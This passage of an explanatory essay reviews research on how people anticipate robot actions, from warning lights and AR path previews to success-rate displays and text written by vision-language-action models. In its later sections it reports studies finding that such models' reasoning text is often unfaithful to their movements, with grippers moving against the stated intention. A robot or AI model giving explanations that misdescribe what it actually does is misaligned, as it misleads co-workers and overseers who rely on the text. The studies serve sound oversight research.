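A co-worker who shares a parts tray with a robot arm may only need to know whether the arm is about to reach into it. A light can show this, so the co-worker doesn't have to remember a rule or apply it under pressure. The Minecraft experts worked more slowly when they had explanations to read, so a light would plausibly serve them better than a decision tree. A light also works with a policy that nobody can describe in words, as long as the robot selects each movement before starting it.

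However, these experiments don't show that people can use a signal within a second. People who saw Sawyer's eyes first looked at the correct square after about 2.5 seconds and chose it after more than 3.5. In Rosen and colleagues' experiment, participants took 12 seconds to judge a path. Viewers of the Spot videos had time to think before answering. Pulling a hand away from a red light is easier than finding one of six colours on a tablet, so people might well react faster at work, but that would have to be tested separately.

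Some robots can't give a full second's warning. An arm that plans its whole route in advance can show the route before it moves, but one that chooses a new action ten times a second may change direction after signaling, which makes a signal that was accurate when it appeared wrong. If an arm makes 1,000 movements in a shift and its light is right 99% of the time, the co-worker will still see about ten wrong signals.

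Knowing the policy is useful when a signal is wrong or missing. If the eyes point to an empty tray, an assembler who knows that the arm never reaches for one can doubt the cue before the arm moves. An assembler without that knowledge has to wait for the movement to contradict the cue. If no signal appears, they may also guess wrongly and still feel fairly confident, as people did when Spot gave no signal.

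A one-second warning also comes too late for many decisions. Before an assembler starts a 30-second gluing step, they need to know whether the arm will use the same fixture in 20 seconds. Designers can partly solve this by showing more of the plan. In *Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu, 2021), 18 people fetched objects near a corridor junction where a robot was roaming. A headset showed them the robot through the walls, with an arrow for its planned direction, so they could take it into account before they met it. The display improved efficiency and made people feel safer.

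But a longer display still shows only the current plan. The robot may abandon that plan when the assembler moves the fixture, and the display can't show the new plan until then. Rosen and colleagues' planner also included a random element and was very unlikely to produce the same path twice between the same two points, so people couldn't rely on a path they had memorised.

The 2019 system partly avoids this problem. Its user can move a virtual gripper to a new position, see the path the arm would take to reach it, and approve or reject that path before the arm moves. People can therefore try out different goals before starting work, rather than seeing the path only a second before the arm moves. Each trial still covers only one case, and the user has to think of the right case to try.

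## Robots run by vision-language-action models

The arm whose path people previewed in a headset planned the whole path before moving. A robot run by a vision-language-action model often has no complete path to show. DeepThinkVLA, one such model for robot arms, chooses ten small movements, the arm makes them, and the model then chooses ten more using new camera images. Its developers can't look up a rule to find out what the next ten will be. Researchers have therefore tried giving people figures for how often a robot succeeds, or text that the model writes about what it is doing.

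### From images and an instruction to movement

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into perception, "brain" and action modules. If an assembler asks a robot arm to hand over a bracket, the arm uses all three.

1. The perception module cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction and, in many models, the positions of the robot's joints.
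2. The brain, usually a large network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, combines these lists. The word "bracket" can then affect how the network processes the patches that show the bracket.
3. The action module turns the result into motor commands. Each DeepThinkVLA command consists of seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

Some models output their commands as tokens, as a language model outputs words. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained one to move a pointer across a table. Each movement lies between −0.05 and 0.05 in each direction. If 50 tokens divide that range equally, each covers 0.002. A movement of 0.0124 falls between 0.012 and 0.014, so the model should output the token for that interval, and the robot moves by the interval's midpoint,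 0.013.

Other models produce continuous numbers, often by a method called flow matching. Suppose a demonstrator moved the gripper 2 cm forward. During training, the program picks a random number, say 5, and mixes it with the 2. An equal mixture is 3.5. The network receives the 3.5 along with the images and the instruction, and learns to output −3, the change from 5 to 2. When working, the robot starts from a new random number and uses the network's output to change it in small steps. If the number starts at 5 and the network outputs −3 at each of ten steps, each step subtracts 0.3 and the result is 2.

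Neither method contains a rule such as "close the gripper once it surrounds the bracket". DeepThinkVLA uses the same 2.9 billion weights for every object and instruction, and an engineer could not find the condition for closing the gripper by reading them.

### Judging a robot by its record

A person who can't learn a robot's rules can still ask how often it succeeds. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested which information helps people judge whether a robot will complete a task. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101.

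The researchers took videos and results for 16 kitchen tasks from published evaluations of physical robots. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, performed five of the tasks, and two smaller multi-task systems performed the rest. For each task, participants saw a request, a still picture of the robot and up to four kinds of information. The table gives the example of moving a green bottle of tea to the refrigerator door.

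| Information | Example | People who found it useful | Significantly better predictions of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated task success rate (ETSR) | The robot estimates that it will succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% | Yes |
| Estimated failure | It may pick up something other than the green tea | 63% | No |
| Success rate on a similar task | It put a can of soup in the refrigerator 4 times out of 5 | 84% | No |
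| Failure on a similar task | It grasped the soup can, then halted | 71% | No |

Every participant saw all 16 possible combinations of this information, including none at all, each with a different task. They rated several statements from 1 to 5, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the robot's real success rate on that task.

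The researchers inferred people's predictions from their responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task", rather than asking for predictions directly. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predicting success and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure. On this measure, people who saw the ETSR predicted correctly 61.9% of the time.

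The paper doesn't report accuracy for people without the ETSR. However, with about 800 answers on each side, a p-value below 0.001 implies a gap of at least eight percentage points or so, which would put those people at roughly 54% or lower. The published success rates also show how well some simple strategies would have done on average:

- Expecting success every time would have been right 66% of the time.
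- Expecting success whenever the ETSR was above 50%, and failure otherwise, would have been right 76% of the time.
- Doing the same with the success rate on the similar task would have been right 49% of the time.

The ETSR was therefore useful information, but either people used it imperfectly or the confidence ratings were a poor measure of how they used it. Someone who answered "neutral" because a task had a 60% success rate would count as predicting failure, and would usually be wrong. Asking people directly whether the robot would succeed might have produced a higher score.

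The 49% helps explain why the most popular kind of information didn't improve predictions. Three lab members had matched the tasks by the skills they seemed to require, but similar tasks often had very different success rates. For example, the robot almost always got the soup into the refrigerator but almost never the tea. A co-worker who has seen a robot arm handle one part well could also wrongly expect it to handle the next part well.

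The ETSR was also unusually accurate for a robot's estimate. It was the actual success rate over 5 to 12 recorded attempts, but the researchers presented it as the robot's own estimate. A robot facing a new task would have no such record, so its estimate would probably be less accurate.

Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, because the average ETSR was only about 76% when they were most confident. But 15 of the 16 tasks had success rates of 80% or lower, so the average could hardly have been much higher.

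### Success rates and movements

People can predict that a robot will fail without knowing what it will do. With an ETSR of 20%, a person can expect trouble with the tea but can't tell whether the arm will grab another bottle, miss or stop halfway. The way a robot fails matters to anyone standing nearby. For example, when the robot failed to move a pot to the sink, it pushed the pot around on the stove towards the edge.

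Descriptions of failures contain this kind of information, but the study's scoring didn't reward people for using it. Someone who correctly expected the robot to pick up the wrong bottle scored the same as someone who expected it to drop the right one. The results therefore show only that failure descriptions didn't help people predict whether the robot would succeed or fail. The descriptions may still help people predict how it will fail.

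In a smaller study by the same team, 14 people watched a physical arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. They made no predictions but rated the four kinds of information, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Two participants raised concerns about the consequences of a failure, which a success rate doesn't measure. One worried about a can damaging their ceramic floor, and the other asked whether a failure could hurt anyone.

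### Text that the robot writes

Some models generate text about what they are doing as they control the robot, using the same network that produces the movements rather than a separate language model. In embodied chain-of-thought, the model generates step-by-step reasoning before it acts. For example, when DeepThinkVLA was asked to turn on a stove, it generated a description of where the stove, the knob and the robot arm were, followed by "The immediate goal is to rotate the knob."

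RT-H uses a shorter intermediate text. According to Wulff and colleagues, the model first breaks the task down into a short-term action, then uses that action as context for choosing the movement. For the assembly arm, the text might be "move the gripper towards the bracket".

Wulff and colleagues trained their own model to produce a sentence and a movement together. They tried putting the sentence before the movement and after it, because the order determines whether a person could correct the robot by editing the sentence.

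| Design | What a person can read | Effect of editing the text |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied chain-of-thought | Objects, their positions and the next steps | The model uses the new text when it chooses movements |
| RT-H | One short-term action | The model uses the new text when it chooses a movement |
| Sentence, then movement | One sentence about the next step | The model can use the new text when it chooses a movement |
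| Movement, then sentence | One sentence about the next step | None, because the model has already chosen the movement |

The movements were slightly more accurate when the model produced them before the sentence. When the sentence came first, producing both improved on producing movements alone in some versions of the model but not in others. The best version scored only 0.16 for how well its movements matched the expert's direction, on a scale where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle. Its sentences shared about half their words with the reference descriptions. A person could therefore read a plausible sentence while the pointer moved in a largely unrelated direction, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the sentence and movement match. They tested the model on recorded examples, without running a robot or showing the sentences to people.

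There is better evidence that people can correct a robot through its text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, cite an earlier experiment with embodied chain-of-thought in which researchers rewrote the text once per attempt, based on human feedback. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. This shows that editing the text can be a useful way to control the robot, but not that people can predict what the robot will do from the unedited text.

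Reading all the text would also be hard work. DeepThinkVLA generates a new text for every ten movements, so an attempt at one of its longest simulated tasks, with a limit of 620 movements, could produce 62 texts.

### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a model's text can match its action, and even improve performance, without being faithful to what produced the action. Suppose a car's text gives a fallen tree in the road as the reason for changing lanes. If the text is faithful, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is gone. If it changes lanes anyway, the text was a rationalisation.

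One study compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, before and after training by trial and error. The later version often predicted a path closer to the human driver's even when an annotator judged that its text had not improved or had become worse. Better driving is therefore weak evidence of better explanations. Changing the text and checking whether the action changes would test more directly whether the text affects the action, but this comparison did not do that.

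Trinh and colleagues did change the text, in simulated tasks with DeepThinkVLA. They replaced object names in the instruction, the text or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They then measured how often the robot still completed the original task, with 600 attempts per row.

| Instruction | Text | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
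| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the model received the wrong instruction, correct text raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. The model must have used the text, because nothing else it received identified the original goal. But its success rate remained 38 points below normal, so it didn't rely on the text alone. The researchers had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points.

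An October 2026 study of the same model, *When Reasoning Helps Action* by Karnik, Lee and colleagues, had a less encouraging result. They kept the instruction fixed and changed only the text, running the same 100 simulated attempts each time.

| Text | Task completed | Batches of movements in which the gripper command changed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
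| Reversed claims about whether the robot is holding something | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong objects | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong positions | 88% | 24.2% |
| Reversed actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Changing the text did alter the gripper commands, but reversing "grasp" and "release" altered them about as often as deleting the text. The text therefore affected the movements but did not direct them as a reader would expect.

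The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Trinh and colleagues' main test used tasks where ten different goals were possible in the same scene, so the model needed words to determine which one to pursue. In other tasks, where the scene revealed more of the goal, putting the wrong objects in the text reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed a loss that small in 100 attempts. The text may therefore help determine which object the robot reaches for but have little effect on when the gripper opens or closes.

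Karnik and colleagues also compared the unedited text with what the gripper did next. About 81% of the texts contained an intention to grasp or release something. During the next ten movements, the fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the matching direction in 9.0% of these cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they did not detectably move.

The last figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a robot that is going to grasp a pot may need several batches of movements to reach it, and the gripper should stay still until then. It is harder to explain why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after texts about releasing an object.

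The researchers trained a second model to detect errors in DeepThinkVLA's text and steer the wording as it was generated. The text's accuracy about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by a language model, but task success hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3% in 1,509 simulated attempts.

The same method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions in 300 difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the original text mentioned a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When the researchers replaced it with text about the arrow, the model's planned path had the car slowing towards a stop. A model's text may describe the scene accurately without affecting its actions, so each model has to be tested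 to see whether its text is a useful guide to what the robot will do.

### How instructions affect the action network

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 have a separate action network that receives the instruction only through the vision-language network. Another October 2026 study, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined what happens to the instruction inside that network. They used 10,000 moments from recorded simulated tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: with a synonym, with a more general word such as "fruit" for "apple", by reversing directions such as "left" and "right", by naming an object that wasn't there, or by deleting it.

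Activation patching is the most direct way to find out which layers matter. Researchers run the model once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one, then copy one layer's internal values from the correct run into the altered run. If this changes how closely the predicted movement matches the recorded demonstration, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

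Running activation patching on every layer takes a lot of computation, so Wulff and Cangelosi mainly used attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of copying a layer's values without copying them. They ran activation patching only on selected layers, to check the estimates.

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, but only weakly to instructions that named an object missing from the scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming a missing object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. An assembler who asks for a part that isn't on the bench may expect the robot to stop, but a robot run by a model with this weakness might fetch something else. The study didn't run the robots, so it didn't test this.

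The estimates agreed closely with activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave opposite results. The detailed findings for π0.5 are therefore much less certain.

Even a reliable measurement would show only that the instruction affects the movement, not that the model understands the instruction, because the researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If they changed the instruction from "the left plate" to "the right plate", a movement towards the right plate and a movement towards the wall would both count as departures from that demonstration.

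### No prediction tests with readers

A brief search found no study in which people read text written by a vision-language-action model and predicted what the robot would do. The tests of faithfulness suggest what such a study might find. When a robot run by DeepThinkVLA moved its fingers noticeably after a text about grasping or releasing, they moved in the matching direction only 37.5% of the time, so a person would have predicted those movements more accurately by assuming the opposite of the text than by believing it.

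People might do better if they used the text to predict which object the robot would reach for, or if they read text from a model like Alpamayo 1.5. To find out, researchers could stop a video before the robot moves and compare the predictions of people who have read the text with those of people who have seen only the images. They would need a separate score for the moments when the text and the movement disagree. Otherwise, text that is usually right could raise the average score and hide the cases where it leads someone to put a hand under a gripper that is about to close.
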